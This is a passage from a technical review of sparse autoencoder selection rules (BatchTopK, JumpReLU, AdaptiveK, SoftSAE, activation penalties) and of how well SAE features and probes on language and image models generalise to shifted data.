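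Lim and colleagues checked whether units in crowded regions were being matched to the wrong neighbour in another SAE by comparing when the matched units were active. The typical correlation was 0.90, while the second-best matches showed almost none. The classifier also worked on GPT-2 small once they rescaled the statistics for that model, scoring 0.772, compared with 0.823 for one trained on GPT-2 itself.

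A unit that reappears in every run may still be wrong, because several runs could learn the same mixture of correlated features if L0 is too low. Lim and colleagues had no list of true features to check against. Their results also suggest that units take a long time to become stable. Of the units they could classify as stable or unstable, only 15 per cent were stable after 50 million tokens, compared with 76 per cent after 1 billion. Huang and colleagues trained their SAEs on 10 million tokens, so many of the units might have changed with more training.

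*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a study of many seeds, models and types of SAE, found that stable units carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable units had little effect individually and mostly responded to infrequent details of wording. Together, however, they occupied much the same region of the input space in every run, which suggests that each SAE divides that region differently. Nobody has yet checked whether the units that vanish under paraphrase are these unstable units. If they are, some of the loss is correct behaviour, because a paraphrase removes the wording they respond to.

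## Letting the number of active units vary

Per-input top-k gives every input the same number of active units. Ayonrinde's per-unit budgets and Liu and colleagues' clipped penalty let that number vary. Of two widely used remedies, one ranks activations across a whole batch and the other gives each unit its own threshold. Some newer methods predict a suitable k from each input. Another option is to keep k fixed and add a penalty that changes the activations before selection.

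### One budget for the whole batch

In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) rank all the activations in a batch of N inputs together and keep the largest kN. If the invented inputs x1 to x4 form a batch and k is 2, BatchTopK keeps eight of the 14 non-zero activations.

| Input | Kept | Discarded | Squared activation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | none | 0 of 2.30 |
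| x2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0025 of 0.25 |
| x3 | 0.4, 0.35 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.06 of 0.34 |
| x4 | 0.75 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.10 of 0.66 |

Per-input top-k with k = 2 also keeps eight activations, but the squares of those it discards add up to 0.92, compared with 0.16 here. The improvement comes from keeping x1's 0.7 and 0.6 instead of x2's 0.05 and x4's 0.3. If the directions are orthogonal and have unit length, no other choice of eight activations loses less.

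*Priors in Time* (2025) expresses the difference between per-input top-k and BatchTopK through Lagrange multipliers, which act here as penalties for making a unit active. Per-input top-k has a separate penalty for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. Under per-input top-k, the penalty is high for x1, where 0.7 is too small to be kept, and low for x2, where 0.05 is enough.

During training, an input's code therefore depends on the rest of the batch, as it does under the per-unit k per cent rule, but the effect should be much smaller because all units are ranked together. Bussmann and colleagues used batches of 4,096 token vectors, so an SAE with 12,288 units ranked about 50 million activations at once.

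After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking. The threshold is the average of the smallest surviving activation in each of a number of batches. In the example, the single batch gives a threshold of 0.35. A new input then keeps every activation that reaches the threshold, regardless of the other inputs. This makes the code reproducible, but new data may not average k active units per input.

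Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B with k set to 16, 32 and 64. At the same average L0, it generally reconstructed the models' activations more accurately than per-input top-k, and its reconstructions worsened the models' predictions less. It activated one unit on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active units were start-of-text markers.

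An independent comparison suggests that BatchTopK's gain over top-k is real but small. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained top-k and BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with five values of k from 20 to 320. BatchTopK explained as much of the variance as top-k, or slightly more, with 3 to 6 per cent fewer active units than its target. On CLIP, a model that encodes images, it had 3 to 9 per cent more active units than its target, and most of its apparent lead over top-k came from these extra units. Interpolating between the top-k results to match L0 leaves BatchTopK ahead by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points of explained variance. The CLIP SAEs were trained on one collection of images and tested on another, which may be why the fixed threshold let too many activations through.

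BatchTopK also treats each token separately, although neighbouring tokens share much of their content. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) found that after a unit becomes active, the model's vectors stay aligned with its direction for some time. Adding a weighted copy of earlier activations to a standard SAE's reconstruction reduced its error on later tokens, while adding activations from unrelated documents did not. This is consistent with the cutoff removing units whose features are still present, but the earlier activations may also be correcting units that are still active.

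Their remedy gives each unit a state h that carries over from one token to the next:

h(t) = λh(t − 1) + (1 − λ)a(t).

Here a(t) is the unit's activation after BatchTopK selection, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the SAE learns for that unit. With λ = 0.9, an activation of 1 on one token gives a state of 0.1, which falls to 0.09 and 0.081 on the next two tokens if the unit is inactive on both. The decoder uses the states, so more than k units can contribute to a reconstruction. When Luo and colleagues limited the decoder to 20 states per token, to match the other SAEs, reconstruction quality did not rise above the range of those SAEs. The main benefit was that units with a large λ tracked slowly changing information, such as the current subject of a text.

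### The activation lottery

A shared cutoff favours units with large activations. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, call this an "activation lottery", in which rare, very large activations crowd out smaller, more informative ones. This need not harm reconstruction, since a large activation usually removes more error than a small one, but the smaller activations may matter more for other uses of the code.

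An alternative, Sampled-SAE, first scores each unit by its activations across the batch. The kℓ highest-scoring units form a candidate pool, where the researcher sets ℓ. BatchTopK then selects activations from this pool. If ℓ is large enough to admit every unit, the method is identical to BatchTopK.

With k = 2 and ℓ = 2, the pool holds four of the five units in the invented table. Scoring units by their sum of squared activations leaves out unit E, so input x3 loses its largest activation, 0.4, and keeps unit A's 0.2 instead. A unit outside the pool is off for every input in the batch, so this method can discard an activation that both BatchTopK and per-input top-k would keep.

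The scores also probably don't do what Oozeer and colleagues intend. They say that one score, the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared activations), ranks a unit with an activation of 10 on half of the inputs above a unit with an activation of 100 on 5 per cent of them. But in a batch of 100, the first unit scores about 71 and the second about 224, so the norm ranks higher the kind of unit it was meant to exclude. Their separate sum-of-squares score produces the same ranking.

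Oozeer and colleagues built artificial data to demonstrate the lottery, with features that were either rare or common and either strong or weak. BatchTopK explained about 99 per cent of the variance, while Sampled-SAE did substantially worse. The researchers attributed the gap to unstable training, which they were still trying to fix. They had not yet measured which kinds of feature each method recovered, so the experiment doesn't show that BatchTopK loses weak features.

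The results on a language model were more favourable. On one layer of Pythia-160M, Sampled-SAE with the norm score and ℓ = 5 did better than BatchTopK on some sparse probing tests. Its accuracy was 74.3 per cent against BatchTopK's 67.6, apparently for classifiers with a single unit, and 85.1 against 80.2 for those with five. The methods were about equal with two units, and BatchTopK was two points ahead with ten. Sampled-SAE also showed less absorption, but it left 4.7 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.5 per cent for BatchTopK, and its units were less consistent between training runs, with an average best-match similarity of 0.18 instead of 0.28.

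### A threshold for each unit

JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced for SAEs in 2024, leaves an activation unchanged if it exceeds its unit's threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. It doesn't rank activations, so a stronger response from one unit can't make it zero out another.

The training loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times L0. As a threshold changes, the loss stays constant until the threshold crosses an activation, and then it jumps, so its ordinary gradient can't be used to train the threshold. JumpReLU training instead uses a straight-through estimator, which approximates the gradient by treating each jump as if it were spread over a narrow window around the threshold. An activation inside the window can then push the threshold up or down. Bussmann and colleagues set the window's width to 0.001. Few activations fall inside it on any one input, but over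 many inputs they provide an estimate of whether raising the threshold would reduce the L0 penalty by more than it would increase the reconstruction error.

For a unit whose direction has length one and overlaps with no other, keeping an activation a reduces the squared error by a² and adds λ to the penalty. The best threshold is therefore √λ, or about 0.32 when λ = 0.1. In the invented table, this threshold keeps the same eight activations as BatchTopK. Every unit has the same best threshold in this case. Separate thresholds become useful when directions overlap, because a unit that gets more interference from its neighbours needs a higher threshold.

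Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK and JumpReLU directly. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error at every L0, and its reconstructions degraded the model's predictions less. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK again had lower error at every L0, but at k = 32 and 64 the model predicted text better from JumpReLU's reconstructions. JumpReLU also did better at high L0 in the probing results in *Sparse but Wrong*. A shared cutoff may therefore discard small activations that the language model uses, although the two methods are also trained differently.

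JumpReLU's practical drawback is that the researcher sets λ, not L0. Reaching a particular L0 takes several training runs, and even then the match is approximate. Bussmann and colleagues note that, for this reason, the original evaluation of JumpReLU compared SAEs with significantly different L0s.

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, report a more serious loss of control in an unusual kind of SAE, the variational SAE. Its encoder produces a mean and a spread for each unit, then draws the activation at random from that distribution. The SAE selects units after the draw, so the noise can change which ones it keeps. Baker and Li trained SAEs of this kind, with 2,048 units and a target of 256 active ones, on a one-layer language model.

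With the noise added to per-input top-k, two passes over the same token shared only about 50 of their 256 active units, compared with 32 for two random selections. In an ordinary top-k SAE, the typical gap between the last activation kept and the first one discarded was 0.0001, so even slight noise could reorder them. JumpReLU also failed, but because the noise moved the number of active units away from its target. This is expected, since noise can lift inactive units over their thresholds and no ranking step removes the surplus. An ordinary JumpReLU SAE adds no such noise, so the result isn't evidence that learned thresholds on their own lose control of L0. It does suggest that noise affects how many units are active under a threshold and which units are active under a fixed k.

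### Predicting k from the input

Stępień and colleagues object that BatchTopK's variation in L0 is largely incidental. An input may have several large activations because several units overlap, rather than because it contains several features. For example, if units A to D had similar directions, x1's four large activations could all come from one feature. They and others therefore train a separate component to decide how many units each input needs.

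In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) set the number of active units according to how complex a text is. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of 250,000 1,024-token passages from 0 to 10, based on vocabulary, sentence structure, density of ideas, specialist knowledge, reasoning and reliance on outside context. They then trained a linear probe (a weighted sum with one weight per dimension) to predict the rating from the language model's vector at the last token. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.72 on Pythia-70M and up to 0.81 on Gemma 2 2B.

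With the default settings, a predicted complexity of c gives

k = 20 + 300/(1 + e^(−6(c/10 − 0.5))),

rounded to a whole number. A score of 3.2 gives 96 active units and a score of 9.2 gives 298. Errors in the probe carry over to k. One passage that GPT-4.1-mini had rated 1.2 received a predicted score of 3.18 and therefore 95 units, when its actual rating would have given it 48.

Yao and colleagues report that AdaptiveK has lower reconstruction error than top-k, BatchTopK and five other kinds of SAE at equal L0, on language models from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. They did not compare it with JumpReLU. They trained all of these SAEs on only 250,000 vectors, whereas Bussmann and colleagues used a billion tokens, so the ranking may not hold at normal scale. AdaptiveK also adds a small L1 penalty and a final phase that trains the probe and the SAE together, so its lead is harder to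 attribute to the varying k.

One of Yao and colleagues' own experiments suggests that varying k contributes little. They changed the steepness of the formula on Gemma 2 2B, so that k ranged from 143 to 225 in the narrowest setting and from 58 to 315 in the widest. The explained variance was 73.8 per cent with the narrowest range and 74.2 per cent with the widest. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. But the average k also rose, from 188 to 232, which should have improved the reconstruction even if every input had received the same number of units. If the method's advantage came from giving more units to complex texts, widening the range should have had a larger effect.

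Rated complexity also may not measure the number of features present. The rating describes a whole passage, while the SAE encodes the vector at a single token. The last word of a difficult legal text may be "the", and the model may need little information at that point. Long words and passive sentences also raise the rating, though they don't obviously require more features than short words and active sentences. On Gemma 2 9B, AdaptiveK assigned k = 267 after ten tokens and 290 after 1,000. Either the number of features in the vector hardly grows as a text gets longer, or the probe measures something other than that number.

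Yao and colleagues show that k rises almost linearly with rated complexity, but their formula computes k from predicted complexity, so this result can't establish whether k matches the number of features truly active on each token. An independent check would need that number, the token's true L0, which nobody knows for a language model.

SoftSAE learns k from the reconstruction error instead of using ratings. A small network takes the input and outputs a number k̂ between zero and an upper limit, which Stępień and colleagues set to twice the target average. Ordinary top-k gives no gradient for k̂, so during training SoftSAE uses a soft version that multiplies each activation by a weight between 0 and 1, where the weights add up to k̂. With k̂ = 2.5, the four positive activations of x1 might have weights of 0.95, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25. Gradient descent can then raise k̂ if that would reduce the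 error.

Without a penalty, the network would activate as many units as possible, so the loss includes a term that grows when the average k̂ exceeds the target. Training must also end with a hard selection, because otherwise the SAE can pass information through units with very small weights, which the decoder can amplify. For the last part of training, Stępień and colleagues freeze the network that predicts k̂, round its output and apply ordinary top-k.

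The table shows their results on Gemma 2 2B. Absorption is the average share of a first-letter feature carried by units other than its main ones, so lower is better.

| Target k | Variance explained, top-k | Variance explained, SoftSAE | Absorption, top-k | Absorption, SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82.8% | 82.1% | 0.255 | 0.299 |
| 40 | 85.7% | 84.6% | 0.275 | 0.226 |
| 80 | 88.2% | 87.4% | 0.159 | 0.093 |
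| 160 | 90.4% | 89.1% | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| 320 | 92.7% | 92.0% | 0.048 | 0.029 |

SoftSAE never reconstructed the activations better than top-k. Its L0 was 5 to 10 per cent below the target, which explains only part of the gap. Its absorption was lower than top-k's from k = 40 upwards, but Matryoshka SAEs had even less at every k up to 160. Training took about six hours, compared with two and a half for the other methods. On this evidence, Stępień and colleagues' case for a learned k depends on the quality of the units rather than on reconstruction.

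The predicted numbers look sensible on images. Pictures of a single bird against a plain background had low values of k̂, and pictures with text or several objects had high ones. Stępień and colleagues then hid parts of complex pictures. Blurring an area or filling it in to match its surroundings lowered k̂ more than covering it with a black rectangle, and they suggest that the network partly treats the rectangle's sharp edges as information. Treating it this way may be correct, since CLIP's own vector could represent a black rectangle. The network learns how many units help to reconstruct the vector, which may differ from the number of things a person sees and from the number of features the model uses. In *Sparse but Wrong*, reconstruction error was lower when units mixed features, which is a reason not to assume that these numbers agree.

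### Penalising activations before selection

In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) leave k unchanged and separately test two penalties on the activations before selection. They use SAEs for three image models, and each SAE has 8,192 units and k set to 32, 64 or 128.

The off-support penalty is the sum of the activations that top-k discards. It covers only units that win on at least one input in the batch, because a unit that never wins gets no gradient from the reconstruction error to counteract the penalty. In the invented batch with k = 2, unit D never wins, so the penalty for x1 is 0.7, from unit C, and excludes D's 0.6. When the penalty also covered units that never won, many more units died. In the worst case, an SAE for CLIP had 2,514 dead units instead of 40.

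This penalty pushes the discarded activations towards zero and leaves the kept ones almost unchanged, so it doesn't remove the negligible values that top-k keeps to fill the budget. It reduces truncation only by making the discarded values small. It doesn't restore the information they contained, and it makes keeping more units at test time a less effective way to recover that information.

The ratio penalty does address negligible winners. It divides the sum of an input's activations by the square root of the sum of their squares, again ignoring units that never win in the batch. The square of this ratio is a rough count of how many units matter. If n activations are equal and the rest are zero, it is exactly n. For x2, with activations of 0.5 and 0.05, it is about 1.2, although two units are active under top-k. Reducing the ratio pushes the 0.05 down and the 0.5 up. The penalty doesn't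 depend on the overall size of the activations, so it avoids the uniform shrinkage that an ordinary L1 penalty causes. But it also favors fewer, larger activations for inputs that really contain many features.

Jacquier and colleagues measured interpretability by the similarity of the images that activate a unit, with higher scores being better. With k = 64, the average score for SAEs trained on CLIP and ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, was 0.464 without a penalty, 0.505 with the off-support penalty and 0.483 with the ratio penalty. All three explained about 82 per cent of the variance. The improvements were larger for one image model and very small for another, where the ratio penalty slightly lowered the average in two cases.

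Lowering k also raises this score, so the off-support penalty can be compared with a smaller k. In five of the six combinations of model and dataset, SAEs with the penalty at k = 64 scored higher than SAEs without it at k = 32. They also reconstructed their inputs better, because they had twice as many active units. On these image models, the penalty made units more coherent with less loss of reconstruction quality than halving k.

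When Jacquier and colleagues kept more units at test time than in training, reconstruction error rose without a penalty, as Gao and colleagues had found well above the training k. With either penalty, it stayed nearly flat. When they kept fewer units than in training, only the ratio penalty helped, because it concentrates the code in the largest activations. On ImageNet, classifiers given enough units reached about 82 per cent accuracy with or without the penalties, but they needed fewer units with the ratio penalty. That penalty therefore moved information about the image's class into the most active units without adding any.

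All of these results come from image models and per-input top-k. Jacquier and colleagues suggest combining the penalties with BatchTopK, which could reduce negligible activations and let the number of active units vary.

The table compares the remedies, including the tests described above.

| Method | Problem it addresses | What varies | What it can still discard | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
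| BatchTopK | Equal budgets for unequal inputs | Active units per input | Weak but informative activations below the shared cutoff | Several teams, with a small gain over top-k in an independent comparison |
| Sampled-SAE | Large, rare activations crowding out others | Active units per input, within a pool | Every activation of a unit outside the pool | Its developers, on one layer of a small model and on artificial data, where it did poorly |
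| JumpReLU | One cutoff for all units | Active units per input and the threshold of each unit | Activations just below a unit's threshold | Several teams, with mixed results against BatchTopK |
| AdaptiveK | Equal budgets for simple and complex texts | k, according to predicted complexity | Large activations on texts that the probe rates as simple | Its developers, on many models but with little training data |
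| SoftSAE | Equal budgets for unequal inputs | k, learned from reconstruction | Activations ranked below the predicted k | Its developers, on one image model and one language model |
| Off-support penalty | Large discarded activations | Nothing, since k is fixed | Features beyond the k largest, now with smaller activations | Its developers, on three image models |
| Ratio penalty | Negligible activations among the winners | The effective number of units, up to k | Features beyond the k largest, and weak ones among the winners | Its developers, on three image models |

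## Whether the selected features carry over to new data

An autoencoder can generalise in three ways. It can accurately reconstruct inputs that were not in its training data. Its code can let a classifier learn from a few labelled examples to recognise new examples of the same kind. Its code can also stay useful under distribution shift, when the kind of data changes, such as from English text in training to French text in use.

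Truncation can help or harm performance on new data. Discarding an activation usually worsens the reconstruction of a new input, but improves it if the activation only duplicates what another unit supplies. A classifier trained on few labels may fit chance patterns in weak activations, and do better without them. Under distribution shift, removing weak activations may stop the classifier from relying on coincidences in its training data, but may also leave it without usable features if the strong units don't respond to the new data.

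Weak activations can also be informative together. Suppose 25 units vary independently, and each unit's average activation differs between two classes by a fifth of a standard deviation. No single unit distinguishes the classes well, but the sum of all 25 differs between them by one standard deviation on average.

To measure the effect of truncation, a study would have to vary k while keeping the dictionary, training data and classifier the same. Most studies change several of these at once.

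### Learning from few labels

Makhzani and Frey tested their convolutional winner-take-all autoencoder on MNIST with different numbers of labelled digits. The table compares its classification error with that of a convolutional network trained only on the labelled digits.

| Labelled digits | Supervised network | Winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.18% | 3.47% |
| 1,000 | 3.21% | 1.92% |
| 5,000 | 1.52% | 1.07% |
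| 10,000 | 0.85% | 0.91% |
| 60,000 | 0.53% | 0.48% |

The autoencoder has a large advantage over the supervised network with 300 labels but none with 10,000 or more, where the results differ by five or six of the 10,000 test images. But the autoencoder learned its filters from all 60,000 training images without labels, while the supervised network was trained only on the labelled ones, so the advantage comes at least partly from the extra images.

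Good features for digits also don't require a selection rule. A scattering network, which uses fixed mathematical filters instead of learned ones, had an error of 4.70 per cent with 300 labels, which achieves two-thirds of the improvement from 7.18 to 3.47 per cent. With 2,000 labels, its error was 1.30 per cent, compared with 1.45 per cent for the winner-take-all autoencoder.

Makhzani and Frey ran a similar test on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. With 1,000 labels, a stack of two winner-take-all networks classified 76.2 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 63.9 per cent for a variational autoencoder. The variational autoencoder was not convolutional, which is a serious disadvantage on photographs. With all of the roughly 600,000 labels, the stack reached 93.1 per cent and a supervised network reached 97.5 per cent.

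Makhzani and Frey switched off the sparsity constraint at test time, so these results measure the filters, not the truncated codes. Coates and Ng came closer to testing truncated codes with few labels on Caltech 101, where per-input selection beat a fixed threshold.

### Probes on SAE units

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE units help with classification when data are scarce or flawed. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each text, they took the vector at the last token from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes to predict the label from either this vector or SAE units.

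Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 units whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard methods applied to the raw vector. Most tests simulated a researcher who tries several methods and uses whichever scores best on validation data, and measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final AUROC.

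| Condition | Range tested | Result with SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample data | Up to 1,024 examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets, slightly worse on average |
| Scarce labels | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average improvement |
| Unequal classes | 5 to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | 0 to 50% of labels flipped | No average improvement |
| Distribution shift | 8 datasets with altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

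Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in the tests with wrong labels and distribution shift, because validation data would have been misleading there. The altered texts included translations, texts with names in a different format, and texts with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

Discarded activations may explain part of these results. SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, while the number of units hardly mattered. But each L0 came from a separately trained SAE, so the directions changed along with the number of active units. The same problem affects the probing peak near an L0 of 200 in *Sparse but Wrong*. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the shift test on an SAE with an L0 of 114 because descriptions of its units were available. They had another SAE of the same width with an L0 of 193, but did not report how the shift results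 changed with L0.

The probes also discard information. On almost all the datasets, accuracy rose as the probe used more units, so limiting it to 16 or 128 reduced accuracy even when the SAE had kept the relevant activations. These SAEs used JumpReLU, not top-k. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated most of the tests with a top-k SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, with an L0 of 55, and again found no advantage, but they did not repeat the shift test.

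Kantamneni and colleagues describe a unit that responded to the phrase "living room" and identified English sentences containing it with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it was inactive on the French phrase. The French phrase may have produced a value just below the unit's threshold, in which case truncation caused the failure. Or the unit's direction may represent only the English words, in which case a lower threshold wouldn't help. The unit's value before the threshold would distinguish these explanations, but they report only the activation after it.

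They tested whether the probes relied on misleading units. For three of the shifted datasets, they had a language model rank the probe's eight units by how relevant their descriptions were, then removed the least relevant. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it, and did not help on the third. The ranking was also imperfect. On the living-room task, the unit ranked last, described as responding to laboratory equipment, had the highest AUROC of the eight on French text.

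Using very few units did help in one case where some labels were wrong. CoLA is a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of its labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, a single SAE unit agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did. A classifier with one input has little capacity to learn individual labelling mistakes. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the single unit must have done worse on those with undisputed labels.

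### Sparse probes and sparse codes

Smith and colleagues had expected sparse probes to have an advantage under distribution shift. A probe can learn noise specific to the training examples, spurious correlations that hold only for the original kind of data, or the true signal, which holds everywhere. They reasoned that a probe limited to a few meaningful units would be less likely to pick up spurious correlations.

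There is theoretical support for the idea. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) considers a classification rule that depends on only s of n available features. If the correct rule is this sparse, then any equally sparse rule that fits all m training examples will, with probability at least 1 − δ, have an error of at most ε on the new data, provided that

m ≥ C · (V + s log n)/(rε) · log(1/(δrε)).

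Here C is a constant, V measures how flexible the rules are, and r measures how well the training data cover the new data on the features the two rules use. Shifts in other features don't matter. The number of available features has little effect because only its logarithm appears. With s = 5, going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the term s log n.

But the theorem applies to rules that use few features, not to codes in which few features are active. A rule can use five units of a code with 200 active ones, and truncating the code to a small k can delete one of those five. The theorem therefore supports choosing a sparse probe when the right features are available, but it doesn't support truncating the code first.

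Smith and colleagues tested the idea by training probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests. The shifted test set contained requests from other sources and used jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training) that did not appear in the 4,046 training examples. Sparse probes with about 20 units did well on new examples like the training data but distinctly worse on the shifted set. A linear probe on the raw vector had an AUROC of about 0.999 even on the shifted set.

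In the comments on their post, the researcher Sam Marks objected that this was not a fair test of SAEs, because sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into understandable concepts. Another reader pointed out that an SAE's output can't contain more information than the vector it encodes, so SAE probes could outperform ordinary ones only if the SAE made the right pattern easier to learn. Poor results for sparse probes are therefore weak evidence about truncation.

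### What the reconstruction leaves out

Smith and colleagues also measured the lost information more directly by training one linear probe on the raw vectors and another on the SAE's reconstructions of them. Neither probe was limited to a few selected units, so errors in selecting units could not affect the comparison. The table shows how much lower the AUROC was with the reconstructions.

| SAE | Training examples | New examples, same kind | Shifted examples |
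|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For the original SAE, the loss was about 27 times as large on shifted examples as on new examples of the same kind. Testing only on familiar data would have made it seem that the SAE had lost almost nothing relevant. The reconstruction apparently kept enough cues to recognise familiar harmful requests, but lost some of the cues that also worked on unfamiliar ones. The probe trained on reconstructions may also have learned to rely on different cues.

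This is good evidence that SAEs discard information that matters under distribution shift, but it doesn't show that the cutoff is responsible. A reconstruction can lack a feature because the feature's unit fell below the cutoff, because no unit represents the feature, or because the directions are wrong. Smith and colleagues did not vary L0 in this comparison. Fine-tuning on chat data reduced the loss by about a fifth, so the original training data probably explain some of the loss.

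In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's reconstruction error vector from the original vector, using about 247,000 token vectors from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE.

This split can help distinguish truncated features from missing ones. Suppose a feature's strength is evenly distributed between 0 and 1 and its direction is orthogonal to all the others. If no unit represents the feature, all of it ends up in the error, where a linear map can predict it perfectly. If a unit does represent it but a cutoff removes every value below 0.5, the error contains the feature only when it is weak. The best linear prediction then explains just 20 per cent of the variance in its contribution to the error. Truncation should therefore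 appear mostly in the unpredictable part of the error, and missing features in the predictable part.

The results of Engels and colleagues fit this pattern. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the unpredictable error stayed roughly constant as SAEs got wider but shrank as L0 increased. This evidence is only suggestive, because the SAEs at different L0 values were trained separately, and features that don't correspond to single directions would also leave unpredictable error.

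Engels and colleagues also replaced the encoder with a greedy search that used the same dictionary and the same number of active units for each input. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 per cent and hardly changed the unpredictable part of the error. The encoder's choice of units therefore accounts for little of the error when the number of active units is fixed. The experiment doesn't show how much the error would fall if more units from the same dictionary were active.

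The language model uses what the SAE leaves out. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. They did not test whether the error contains information about labels or matters more under distribution shift.

### Dictionaries that fit the old data

Truncation during training can also harm generalisation by tilting the dictionary's directions. In the earlier example with two features and one active unit, the tilted dictionary had the lower error on the training data because the features often occurred together. Suppose that they never occur together in new data, and each occurs alone on 30 per cent of inputs. The correct dictionary then has no error, while the tilted one has an expected error of 0.083. Changing k at test time wouldn't correct the tilted directions.

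*Stop Probing, Start Coding* tests new combinations of features on artificial data. For example, the training data might contain features 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but 1 and 3 together only in the test data. SAEs recovered the features poorly on the new combinations at every level of sparsity tested. A search run separately for each input recovered the features almost perfectly when it used the true dictionary, but not when it used an SAE's. Truncation could still be partly responsible, because the selection rule may have helped to produce the SAE's poor directions.

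The paper also argues that linear probes on raw vectors should struggle with new combinations of concepts. If a model has a million concepts and 100 are active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000 dimensions. Smith and colleagues' nearly perfect linear probe shows that linear probes can still work well on some concepts despite this limit.

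The training data also matter. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on clinical text with general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. Across different widths and sparsity levels, the specialised SAEs left less error on clinical text, and a linear map could predict less of the remaining error. The general SAEs had apparently missed features that a dictionary could have represented. A general SAE's poor performance in a new field may therefore come more from missing units than from the cutoff.

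*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) fills such gaps by training a second SAE on the error a general SAE leaves on texts from a particular field, then adding the two outputs. The second SAE provides new directions, but it also makes more units active on each input, so an improvement could come from either change.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) examined a single concept, whether a question can be answered. It compared probes on one or a few SAE units with probes on the raw vectors, and repeated the raw-vector probes on ten random training samples to measure their variability. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, the paper found that SAEs trained on general data often fail to find concepts that carry over between fields. The comparison can't separate the effect of the cutoff from that of the SAE's training data.

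Changing how an SAE is trained can improve its results under distribution shift. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) adds a masking-based term to the training objective. The added term substantially improved the accuracy of SAE probes on shifted data, although probes on raw vectors still did better. It also improved ordinary sparse probing at every level of sparsity tested. The paper attributes the poor generalisation of standard SAEs to shortcuts learned in training, and its results suggest that the number of active units isn't the only cause.

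Results on images are more favourable to SAEs. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), classifiers using SAEs were more accurate on shifted images than those using the original embeddings. Top-k SAEs also reconstructed shifted images well. But the type of SAE made little difference to classification, so the gain probably didn't depend on the selection rule. The SAEs also had eight times as many units as the embeddings had dimensions, which alone could have helped a classifier. The study varied sparsity only across separate training runs.

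A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would freeze one SAE, change only the number of activations it keeps, retrain the same kind of probe each time and measure accuracy on shifted data. An SAE trained to work at many values of k, such as HierarchicalTopK, would suit this test better than an ordinary top-k SAE.
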